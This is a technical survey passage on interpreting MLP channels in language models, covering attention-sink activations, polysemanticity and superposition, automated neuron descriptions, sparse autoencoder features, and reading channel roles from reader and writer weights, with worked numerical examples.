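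In Llama 2 7B, certain channels in the responsible layer have two unusual properties. Their gate reader and linear reader point in nearly the same direction, and their writers have exceptionally large entries for the affected coordinates. Parallel readers make the activation grow with the square of the input. For example, if the two readers are identical and their dot product with the input is 1, the activation is Swish(1) × 1 = 0.73. If the dot product is 10, the activation is about 100, which is 137 times as large. The large writer entries magnify the result further.

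*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a compatible account. A single coordinate of the layer's input controls the effect. When that coordinate is extreme, the layer's output approaches a mixture of the output vectors of a few channels, which are columns of the down-projection matrix.

The model normalises the stream before each MLP layer, so the input's direction matters more than its length. These channels therefore detect a direction, and the first token's stream points that way. Other tokens' streams can point that way too. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." produces massive activations mainly at "Summer" and at the first full stop. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports a case with massive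 activations at the first, twenty-first and twenty-second tokens, and traces them to the MLP's channels in layer 2.

A channel that is active at the first token and at the first full stop of every text has perfect recall for position one but a precision of only 50%. If it stays inactive at later full stops, it isn't a full-stop detector either. The tokens in these examples are all attention sinks, which later tokens attend to strongly regardless of what the sinks mean, and "attention sink" describes what the channel tracks better than position or identity does. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that after the layer where the amplification happens, the first token's residual stream points in almost the same direction whatever the input, so the identity of that token matters very little from then on.

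Some models put a special start token before every text. Because that token always comes first, a channel that responds to it could be tracking either its position or its identity. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 such channels in their GPT-2 models, many of them apparent duplicates. Leaving the start token out, or placing a second one in the middle of the text, would show which property a given channel tracks.

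The first token can also distort a search for other labels. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1,000 at position one, and elsewhere has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In texts of 2,048 tokens, the label "first position" accounts for 99.8% of the channel's variance, so a label that ignores the first token can account for at most 0.2%, however well it explains the rest. Mutual information with on/off activity, by contrast, gives the first token little weight, and a channel that is active only there scores 0.004. A count of position channels therefore needs to report position one separately and exclude it from the main calculation.

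## Channels that respond to several unrelated things

The triggers of an attention-sink channel may all share one property. Many other channels have triggers with nothing in common that anyone has found.

Much of the evidence comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, in which Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. The features fell into ten groups, including parts of speech, programming languages, two-word phrases and the occupations of people named in the text. Probes limited to a few channels generally did better in larger models, especially for programming languages and facts about people, but model size made little difference for parts of speech and two-word phrases.

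Particular prefixes and suffixes are close to token identity. A probe on a whole layer could identify them fairly well, but a probe on a few channels could not. The researchers suspect that dedicated channels would add little, because a prefix belongs to a single token and the token's embedding already encodes it. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same is true of the words that do have channels in OPT and GPT-2.

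### Reading "social security" from three channels

Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 two-token phrases, such as "social security", that have a meaning neither token has alone. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short texts that end with it, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by a different first word. The probes used only the activations at the last token, so they could succeed only by detecting the combination.

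For every phrase, many individual channels passed this test almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, the same channels were also active at a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One channel in the 70M model responds to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to the fragment "International Coven". All the phrase channels had higher recall than precision.

A model can nevertheless identify the phrase by combining several such channels. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three channels in one early layer that are all active at "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each is also active at other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in their data. Invented numbers show how this is possible:

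| Phrase | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| side effects | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| credit card | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Each channel is most active at some other phrase, so an argmax test or a list of top examples would never connect it with "social security". A threshold of 7 on the sum identifies "social security" without error, because the other phrases differ from channel to channel.

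The information is distributed but still aligned with the channel axes. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best channels in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures of its channels. The single channels predicted the phrases better, and one to five of them usually stood out from the rest.

### Why channels would share features

The usual explanation is that a model has more things to detect than it has channels. GPT-3 has about 5 million channels, and Gurnee and colleagues think it probably has information about more people than that. Most names run over several tokens, so the embeddings of single tokens can't record who a person is. The model has to detect the sequence of tokens, and if there are more sequences to detect than channels, the average channel has to help detect more than one.

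How much harm the resulting interference does depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose a layer has two ReLU channels for three features: A (the previous token is a comma), B (the text is French) and C (the token is a number). Each feature is either present or absent, and occurs independently on a share $p$ of tokens. The layer can give A and B a channel each and either ignore C or let C activate both channels.

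| Feature present | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| C only | 1 | 1 |

If several features are present, their activations add up. A later layer can then estimate the features as

$$\hat A = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1-a_2),\quad \hat B = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2-a_1),\quad \hat C = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2-1)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two activations. If only C is present, the estimates are 0, 0 and 1, which is correct. They are also correct for A alone, for B alone and for no feature at all.

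Errors occur only when features coincide. After a comma in French text, the activations are (1, 1), exactly as for a number in English text. The estimates miss both the comma and the French and wrongly indicate a number, for a total squared error of 3. If C occurs together with either A or B, its estimate is 2 instead of 1, an error of 1. With all three present, the error is 6. The expected error per token is therefore

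$$3p^2(1-p) + 2p^2(1-p) + 6p^3 = 5p^2 + p^3$$

while ignoring C costs an error of 1 whenever C is present, or $p$ on average.

If each feature occurs at 1% of tokens, sharing channels gives an error of 0.0005, while ignoring C gives an error of 0.01, twenty times as much. At 25%, sharing gives an error of 0.33 and ignoring C gives only 0.25. The two errors are equal at about 19%. Training reduces error, so it should favour the shared channels when features are rare. Both channels are then polysemantic, and channel 1 has a precision of only about 50% for commas.

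*Toy Models of Superposition* found this pattern in small trained networks, which packed more features into the same space when the features were rarer. Gurnee and colleagues explain it by distinguishing two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when one of two features is present and could be mistaken for the other. A nonlinearity can often remove it, as ReLU does in the example by turning negative estimates into zero. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present and is much harder to remove. As independent features become rarer, the frequency of simultaneous interference falls in proportion to $p^2$, while the benefit of representing a feature falls only in proportion to $p$.

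Phrases are an extreme case, because no token can complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so the two never interfere with each other at the same token. The same is true of exact positions and of vocabulary entries, since every token has one of each. By this argument, the labels that are easiest to imagine having their own channels are also particularly easy to store in shared channels.

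The negative bias in the formula for C also suggests how to look for superposition in a real model. Without the −1, a comma alone would register as a number. Gurnee and colleagues expected channels that detect phrases in superposition to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases. They found this combination far more in early layers than in later ones, and concluded that roughly the first quarter of MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is indirect, because a channel dedicated to a single rare feature would also need a negative bias to stay inactive when that feature is absent.

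### Channels for French, Go and patents

Some features are poorly suited to sharing a channel. The language of a text, for example, matters for predicting nearly every token in it and can coincide with almost any other feature. Gurnee and colleagues therefore guessed that such context features would be the most likely to have channels of their own. They averaged each channel's activations over whole texts and probed for the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files and the collection each document came from.

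Researchers found channels that are active at almost every token of French text and hardly anywhere else, and similar ones for the programming language Go and for US patent documents. Most were in the middle layers. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one channel in Pythia 1B is active at "return" only in Go code. When the researchers fixed a French channel at zero, Pythia 70M's loss on French text rose by 8% on average. In Pythia 6.9B, which has about 43 times as many channels, the rise was only 0.2%.

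Even so, the researchers call these channels only "seemingly" monosemantic, because proof would be extremely difficult. A proof would need an exact definition of French, and the channels don't follow the obvious one. A French channel is also active at French names in text in other languages, and many of the code channels are inactive in comments. The proof would also require checking the definition on billions of tokens, because a smaller sample could miss a rare second trigger.

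Suppose a French channel is also active on a chemical term that occurs once in a million tokens. A sample of 100,000 tokens has only a 10% chance of containing the term. A sample of 10 million would contain it about ten times, but if a tenth of the text is French, those ten activations would be easy to miss among a million activations on French. The channel's precision for French would be 99.999%, so it would satisfy a 95% rule like the one for OPT's token detectors without being monosemantic in the strict sense.

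### Small MLPs with more channels than they need

If channels are shared because there are too few of them, a layer with plenty should have more single-purpose channels. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026) studied such a case, using networks that had 4,096 channels in one hidden layer.

Each input to these networks is a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 equally common clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. In cluster 7, for example, the seventh number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. Each of the next 25 numbers matters in only one cluster, so in cluster 7 the correct output depends only on the seventh number in this second group. The last ten are noise. The network learns only to predict the output.

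The study counts a channel as specialised if its input weights are concentrated almost entirely on the two numbers that belong to one cluster. It then measures separately whether the channel is active mainly on that cluster. For a channel with activation $h$ that specialises in cluster $c$, the monosemanticity score is

$$M = \frac{E[h^2 \mid \text{cluster } c]}{\sum_{r=1}^{25} E[h^2 \mid \text{cluster } r]}$$

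If a channel's activation is always 0 or 1, this score equals the channel's precision for the cluster. A channel equally active on all 25 clusters scores 1/25, or 0.04.

The shares depended strongly on the nonlinearity. (ReGLU is a gated layer like SwiGLU, but with ReLU in the gate.)

| Nonlinearity | Channels in use | Specialised, as a share of those in use | Specialised channels with $M$ above ½ | Share of channels in use that pass both tests |
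|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | 41% |

The first column gives the number of channels in the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance, and the last column is the product of the two before it. Chance can't explain the specialised channels, because almost none remained when the researchers randomised the directions of the weights. But with every nonlinearity, more of the channels in use failed the combined test than passed it. The threshold of ½ is also low, since a 0/1 channel could pass even if nearly half of its activations fell on other clusters.

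In this setup, a channel can be specialised without being monosemantic. The number that determines the output in cluster 7 varies in the same way in every other cluster, where it is irrelevant. A ReLU channel that reads only this number counts as perfectly specialised in cluster 7, but it is equally active in every cluster and scores 0.04. The score rises to about 0.98 if the channel also reads the number that marks cluster 7, with a weight of 3, and has a bias of −3. The marker's contribution then cancels the bias inside cluster 7, where the channel is active about half the time, while the bias keeps it almost completely inactive elsewhere.

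These results depend on conditions that a language model rarely meets. The clusters are equally common, well separated and mutually exclusive, each has its own rule for the output, and there are 164 channels for every cluster. A substantial share of channels still specialised in a second experiment, where the directions marking different clusters were not at right angles. The language of a text is a reasonable counterpart to these clusters, since French follows its own rules and there are few languages compared with channels. Token identity is a différent case, because a vocabulary of 50,000 has more entries than most layers have channels. The study is therefore compatible with the superposition argument, which concerns layers with too few channels for their features.

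### Describing channels in words

Probes can find only the features that a researcher thought to label. Another method is to collect the texts that activate a channel and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used this method with GPT-4 to describe the channels of a GPT-2 model.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, object that most such methods give each channel a single description, which becomes vague if the channel has several triggers. Their own method allows for more than one:

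1. GPT-4o reads the excerpts with the channel's highest activations and drafts several descriptions.
2. It splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'".
3. A clustering program groups conditions with similar wording. Each group counts as one meaning.
4. GPT-4o rewrites one description from each group up to five times, guided by the scores of earlier versions.

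A second model reads each description together with new excerpts and predicts the channel's activation at each token. The description's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Liu and colleagues applied the method to four layers in each of three gated models. Each range below spans the four layers' averages.

| Model | Meanings per channel | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
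|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Rewriting raised the average by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Even in the best layer, where the average was 0.66, a typical description accounts for less than half of the variance in activation.

We can't infer from the counts how many meanings a typical channel has. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active channels in each layer, and such channels are less likely to have a single narrow trigger. The excerpts also come from the top of the activation range, so they leave out strongly negative activations, which are common in gated layers. The number of meanings is the number of groups that the clustering program found among GPT-4o's sentences, so it depends partly on how GPT-4o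 phrases things.

### What the top examples leave out

The channel that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven" also responds to the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", which accounted for 16 of its 20 highest activations across 10 billion tokens. Gurnee and colleagues point out that someone who read only those 20 excerpts would not know about the channel's other triggers.

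A difference in activation strength can make all of a channel's top examples share one trigger, even when that trigger is rare. Suppose a channel is active at 10,000 tokens in a sample. German fragments trigger it at 500 of them, with an average activation of 10, and various English phrases trigger it at the other 9,500, with an average of 5. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The highest English activation will be around 8.7, while the 20 strongest German ones will all be above about 11.7. The top 20 examples will therefore all be German, although German fragments account for only 5% of the channel's activations.

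Researchers can fix this by also describing examples drawn at random from all levels of activation. If a description fits only the strongest examples, the mismatch will show at the middle levels.

As with single-channel probes, high scores can arise without training. If we again ignore position and attention, the top examples for a first-layer channel in an untrained model will all contain the same token, say "weather". The obvious description is then "activates on the word *weather*".

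We can estimate this description's score. Before the ReLU, the channel's values over a vocabulary of 50,000 follow a bell curve, and the highest is about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. In excerpts of 50 tokens that each contain "weather" once, the description predicts a high activation at that token and none elsewhere. The channel is also weakly active at about half of the other tokens, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations is still about 0.67.

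That is slightly higher than any of the averages in the *NeuronScope* table, even though the channel is untrained. The comparison is rough, because those averages come from deeper layers of gated models, and deeper untrained layers mix in other tokens through attention. But it shows that a score of 0.6 has no clear meaning until someone runs the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. Liu and colleagues compare their scores only with those of their own method without the rewriting step. That comparison shows that rewriting helps, but not how much of the score reflects training.

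### Different meanings at different strengths

A channel's several triggers might still be distinguishable if each produced its own level of activation. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that this is common. They studied hidden-state coordinates near the end of the network rather than MLP channels, so their results are at most suggestive for channels.

They first looked for polysemantic coordinates by taking the 30% with the largest average absolute values for each category of text. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets would share about 30%, but this comparison is misleading because a coordinate that stays near 100 for all text is in every category's top 30% without responding to any category.

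Their more informative analysis compares the full distribution of values for each category. Within a category, a coordinate's values roughly follow a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often have different centres. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each category a range:

$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\,\sigma]$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinate for that category. If the curve is exactly normal, this covers about 98.8% of its values.

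The ranges are distinct only if the centres are far apart. With a standard deviation of 1 and centres at 0 and 1, the first category's range, from −2.5 to 2.5, also contains 93% of the second category's values. The two ranges stop overlapping only when the centres are at least 5 apart.

The paper's abstract describes the overlap as minimal, which its measurements support mainly for models with additional training on the categories being compared. After BERT was trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 types, 86% of comparisons between two types had an overlap below a quarter. In Llama-3.2-3B, which had no such training, only 18% of comparisons between news topics were that low, and 28% were above three quarters. For emotions, the figures were 4% and 42%.

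An intervention in Llama had a similar result. Setting the top 30% of coordinates for one news topic to zero reduced accuracy on that topic by 93 percentage points and on the other topics by 66. Setting them to zero only when their values fell in that topic's range reduced accuracy on the topic by the same amount, but on the others by 48. Using ranges made the intervention more selective, but a method that isolated one topic would have left accuracy on the others almost unchanged.

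It is also unclear how a model would use a middle range of a channel's activations. If three categories produce activations of 1, 2 and 3, a later channel with a suitable bias can respond to the third alone. Responding to the second alone takes at least two more ReLU channels, one to detect values above 1 and another to cancel the first one's output above 2. Researchers can therefore easily find information in a middle range that the next layer can't easily use.

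### Are SAE features better separated?

Another approach is to look for new units that each have a single meaning, rather than for order within the original ones. These can be the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that each feature has one meaning. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* by comparing how well SAE features and the original units separate the categories in five labelled datasets.

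For a unit and $k$ categories, let $f_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activations in category $i$ and $\bar f$ the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy in bits, the separability score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The numerator is the mutual information between the activation and the category when all categories are equally common. The square of the score is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the category that knowing the unit's activation removes. A unit scores 0 if its activation distributions are identical for all categories, and 1 if they do not overlap.

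These are the average scores for Gemma-2-2B and for two SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features:

| Dataset | Original units | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of names | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

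For news topics, a unit with the original average removes about 13% of the uncertainty, and a feature with the larger SAE's average removes about 50%. Sparser SAEs also did better. The smaller SAE scored 0.650 for news topics with 116 features active at a time and 0.567 with about 285. SAEs had the same advantage in a version of DeepSeek-R1.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule. Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the maximum score of 1 if it is active for only one category. SAE features are often inactive, so a rare feature can score 1 because it was active a few times in one category and never in the others. If a fifth of the features scored 1 this way and the rest were no better than the original units, the average for news topics would rise from 0.37 to 0.49. Shuffling the category labels and recomputing the scores could measure this effect.

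A larger problem for the question of channels is that the original units are again hidden-state coordinates, which are a weak baseline because they lack a privileged basis. MLP channels might separate the categories better. The study also found that SAE features can remain polysemantic. Among the 80 features with the highest average activation for each part of speech, about 18% were common to all four in the smaller SAE, compared with about 38% for the original units.

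### How finely to divide a meaning

The number of channels counted as polysemantic depends on which triggers are treated as related. Gurnee and colleagues use "faceted" for a channel with several related triggers, such as knives, forks and spoons, and "polysemantic" for one with unrelated triggers, such as dice and poetry. They admit the distinction is subjective because "related" has no formal definition.

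The examples in *NeuronScope* show that whether a channel's meanings count as unrelated depends on how broadly one defines a feature. For one channel in Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier method gave a single description, roughly "names of certain US cities, often with a university nearby". Liu and colleagues' method found three meanings: the town name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. The first is an example of the second, which falls within the third. Another channel has six meanings, all about computer code. Someone who counts "town names" and "unusual code" as single features would call both channels faceted at most.

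The choice of label can also hide a second trigger. One Pythia channel identified titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 on the probe's dataset, but titles made up less than half of its activations in the raw counts. Nearly all the others were at section headings. Whether the channel is polysemantic depends on whether titles and headings count as separate features or as one. Channels that seemed to detect players of particular sports turned out to respond to those sports in general, except for the supposed ice hockey channel, which seems to respond to text about Canada.

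Needing several channels to read a label doesn't prove superposition either. A label such as "athlete" might be a union of separate channels for footballers, baseball players and so on. Only one of these is active for each athlete, whereas a shared code has several active together, so checking which channels are active at the same time can distinguish the two. This check doesn't work for labels that combine several properties. If a model has separate channels for women, living people and footballers, all three are active for a living female footballer, and a probe for that label needs all three even if each channel is monosemantic.

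Larger models complicate the comparison further. A small model may have one channel for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate channels for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" would need more channels in the larger model, so the code would look more distributed even though each channel is more specific.

Token identity has the same problem on a smaller scale. The OPT channel that responds to seven forms of "school" has one trigger if we count words and seven if we count vocabulary entries. The rule for token detectors doesn't require choosing between these counts, because it accepts any short list of entries, related or not. A channel that responded only to "school" and "Tuesday" would therefore count as a token detector, even though most people would call it polysemantic.

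## Reading a channel's role from its weights

Unlike counts, probes and descriptions, a channel's reader and writer vectors don't depend on which texts researchers run through the model. Both are vectors in the residual stream, so researchers can compare them directly with the vectors the model uses for individual tokens.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every vocabulary entry (a logit) by multiplying the stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per entry. The higher the score, the more probable the token. Multiplying a writer by the same matrix gives the channel's vocabulary projection:

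$$z_t = w_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. The channel promotes the tokens with the highest $z_t$ and suppresses those with the lowest. For instance, the toy channel from the first section has the writer (0, 0.5, −1). If " apple" has the unembedding vector (1, 2, 0) and " lemon" has (3, 0, 1), their projections are 1 and −1. With an activation of 2, the channel raises the score of " apple" by 2 and lowers that of " lemon" by 2, if we ignore the final normalising step and anything later layers do.

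These are real lists for three token detectors in the 66B OPT model, from *Neurons in Large Language Models*:

| Word that activates the channel | Most promoted tokens | Among the most suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| title | holder, holders, Shot, sponsor | title, titles |
| weather | patterns, conditions, pattern, condition | weather, Weather |
| school | girl, boy, House, district | school, schools, School |

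The promoted tokens are mostly plausible next words, such as "holder" after "title" or "patterns" after "weather". Someone who saw only the promoted tokens would not guess that the third channel detects the word "school".

One can compare a channel's reader (its input weight vector) with the token embeddings to see which tokens tend to activate the channel. This works best in the first layer, where the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding. If the model has learned position vectors, one can compare the reader with those too, to see which positions tend to activate the channel.

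### The key-value account and its exception

This way of reading MLP layers goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy, 2021). Voita and colleagues quote its claim that each reader is a key that correlates with patterns in the training text, and each writer is a value that corresponds to a distribution over the vocabulary. The layer adds up the values whose keys match the current stream.

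The "school" channel fits this account, but OPT's position channels don't. The strongest of them respond to a range of positions whatever the text, so their keys match no textual pattern. Their output weights don't seem to correspond to a meaningful distribution over tokens. This is unsurprising if the channels pass position on to later layers, since the vocabulary has no token for "position 300". A list of top tokens that looks like noise is therefore not evidence that a channel lacks a clear role.

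### Splitting a channel's weights into components

A list is also hard to interpret if the writer combines several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, introduce ROTATE, a method that splits a single reader or writer into parts without running the model on any text. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution is dominated by extreme values:

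$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t=1}^{V}\left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose a writer gives 20 school-related tokens a score of 10, and the other scores in a vocabulary of 50,000 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis is about 6.5. An equal blend of this writer and a similar one for the weather, kept at the same length, has 40 high-scoring tokens, but their scores are only around 7, and the kurtosis falls to about 4.7. As more concepts are blended in, the kurtosis approaches 3. High kurtosis therefore suggests a single concept, but it can't show that the extreme tokens belong together. For example, a writer that gave all 40 school and weather tokens a score of 10 would have a kurtosis of about 9.4.

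As a check, Avrahamy and colleagues measured the kurtosis of writers in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median writer had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random channels from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. Some of this agreement is expected, because those writers already had coherent vocabulary lists.

Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

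$$-\lambda\,\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(v,w)$$

where $U$ is the unembedding matrix and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original weights. In the example, turning the blend into the pure school direction raises the kurtosis from 4.7 to 6.5 but costs 0.29 in similarity, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.1. ROTATE then masks the tokens with the most extreme scores, which forces the next search to find something else, here the weather. The researchers ran 50 searches for each weight vector.

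They call the results "vocabulary channels". Each is only a part of one channel's weights, so "vocabulary components" is a less confusing name.

The experiments covered 100 random channels in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To test the components of a gate reader, the researchers took the 1,000 inputs that activated the channel most and matched each to the component that pointed most nearly in the direction of the stream. They then removed one component at a time:

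$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w\cdot v)\,v$$

with $v$ scaled to length 1. Removing the matching component brought the activation close to zero, while removing a different one left it almost unchanged. The first result follows partly from the matching, which picks the component with the largest dot product with the input. The second is more informative, because components that overlapped heavily would have disturbed each other's inputs.

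Writers need a different test, since all of a writer's components contribute whenever the channel is active. Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the writer into the model in place of a token, after a prompt that leads the model to repeat its input. They measured how often the output contained one of a component's 50 top tokens. Removing that component from the writer cut the frequency by 87% to 90%. Removing a different component raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation.

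A language model also described each component in words, and the researchers tested whether new texts written to fit the description activated the channel more than neutral texts did. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of components passed, compared with 17% to 25% for a chance baseline and 33% to 49% for sparse autoencoder features. In Gemma, more than half of the components failed.

Combining the components' descriptions helps most where the top examples are misleading. On inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation in Llama, a judge model chose the combined descriptions 63% to 69% of the time over descriptions based on the strongest activations. But the combined descriptions don't come from weights alone, because the language model that wrote them was also given texts that matched each component.

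### Writers that work against their readers

Each channel in the OPT table suppresses the word that activates it. This holds for more than 80% of OPT's token detectors, the channels that are active for a short list of tokens and almost nothing else. Voita and colleagues point out that the residual stream starts as the current token's embedding and has to end as a prediction of the next token. These channels explicitly remove information about the current token, although models could instead let new contributions outweigh it.

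A random writer would point away from a given word about half the time, so 80% is well above chance. Giving each detector another detector's trigger words could refine this baseline, since these writers may lower the scores of common words in general.

Oh and colleagues apply this kind of re-pairing to whole layers, looking for channels they call opposed. The toy channel is an example. The dot product of its reader, (1, 0, 2), and its writer is −2. At "an", the channel adds (0, 1, −2) to the stream. If it then read the stream again, its input would be −2 instead of 2, so it would be inactive.

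Their main test keeps all of a layer's readers and writers but randomly changes which writer goes with which reader. Unlike renumbering the channels, this changes what the layer computes. The statistic is based on the Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each coordinate of the layer's output changes when each coordinate of the stream changes slightly:

$$C(J) = \frac{\langle J, J^\top\rangle}{\lVert J\rVert^2}$$

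The numerator is the sum of each entry times its mirror image across the diagonal, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all entries. $C$ is 1 if the table is symmetric and −1 if every entry is the negative of its mirror image. In every trained model tested this way, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 random ones. Before training, its score fell within their range.

So training determines which writer goes with which reader, but this test can't show whether the cosine between them is positive or negative. For a single channel, $C$ is the square of this cosine. The toy channel has a cosine of −0.8 and a $C$ of 0.64, and reversing its writer would leave $C$ the same.

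Oh and colleagues found the sign by averaging each channel's reader over a sample of text, accounting for the nonlinearity and the normalising step, and multiplying the result by the writer. In their three models with 405 million parameters, 83.2% of channels were opposed, compared with about half before training. The share was 98.5% among the 16 most strongly paired channels in each layer. The raw weights alone give the same sign for 96% to 99% of channels in these models and in their smaller 124-million-parameter models.

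The 83% figure and OPT's 80% are similar partly by coincidence. The OPT figure covers only token detectors and compares the writer with particular words, while Oh and colleagues' figure covers every channel and compares the writer with whatever the reader responds to, which might be a word, a position or a mixture that nobody can name. So opposition, though common, doesn't identify what a channel tracks.

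### How few channels act on the next token directly

Oh and colleagues also classified every channel in the 405-million-parameter models by the effect of its contribution. They counted a channel as moving the next-token scores if it changed them by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores. For example, if the top two tokens score 12 and 8, the channel has to change the scores by more than 1.

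About one channel in twelve passed, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten made contributions that opposed their own readers and affected the readers of later layers, but moved the scores by less than the threshold.

A vocabulary list therefore directly describes the role of only about 8% of these channels. That share depends on the chosen cutoff, and larger or gated models might differ. For the other channels, the list still shows which tokens the channel's output direction points towards. But their main effect comes through later channels, which may respond to that direction for reasons that have little to do with those tokens.

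It is then more useful to compare a writer with later readers than with the vocabulary. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows that readers taken from the weights are accurate enough for this. In one experiment on a GELU model, the researchers added a layer-10 channel's reader direction to the stream at layer 8. The channel's activation rose by 24.1 standard deviations, and "around", the token its writer promotes, moved from rank 1,116 to rank 32. With the channel switched off, the same addition moved "around" only from rank 981 to 869, so about 90% of the effect had passed through that channel. Over twelve channels the figure was 86%, compared with 55% when the researchers estimated the direction from activations.

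### Six classes of gated channel

A gated channel has two readers, so its writer can align with either, both or neither. Gerstner and Schütze sort channels into six classes, treating two vectors as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5 and as opposed if it is below −0.5. The sign of the cosine with the gate reader doesn't affect the class.

| Writer compared with the linear reader | Writer aligned with or opposed to the gate reader | Writer roughly unrelated to the gate reader |
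|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposed | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly unrelated | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all channels belong to one of the first five classes, and about half of the channels in layers 7 to 11 do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment channels, which strengthen a direction they detect when the gate's own condition holds. Chance can't explain this, because two random directions in a stream of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

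One such channel in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when the stream already points to that word, as it does after "Oh". Its two readers both detect "well" although they are nearly perpendicular, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can each be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A low cosine between two readers therefore doesn't prove that they detect different concepts.

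In all 12 of their models, the early-middle layers show mostly enrichment and the final layers tend towards depletion. In GPT-2, by contrast, channels whose writers oppose their readers are mostly in earlier layers, where OPT's token detectors also suppress the tokens that trigger them. *Weakening Neurons*, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, divides gated channels into strengthening and weakening ones. According to Oh and colleagues, it uses the same kind of cosine and compares it with the cosine of mismatched readers and writers.

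*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) shows why it is misleading to conclude from the weights alone that gated layers strengthen what they read while plain layers weaken it. In the middle layers of ten gated models, 53% to 91% of channels have weights that would strengthen what they read. But at any given token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed, meaning their input is zero or negative. Swish and GELU are negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate reverses the channel's effect.

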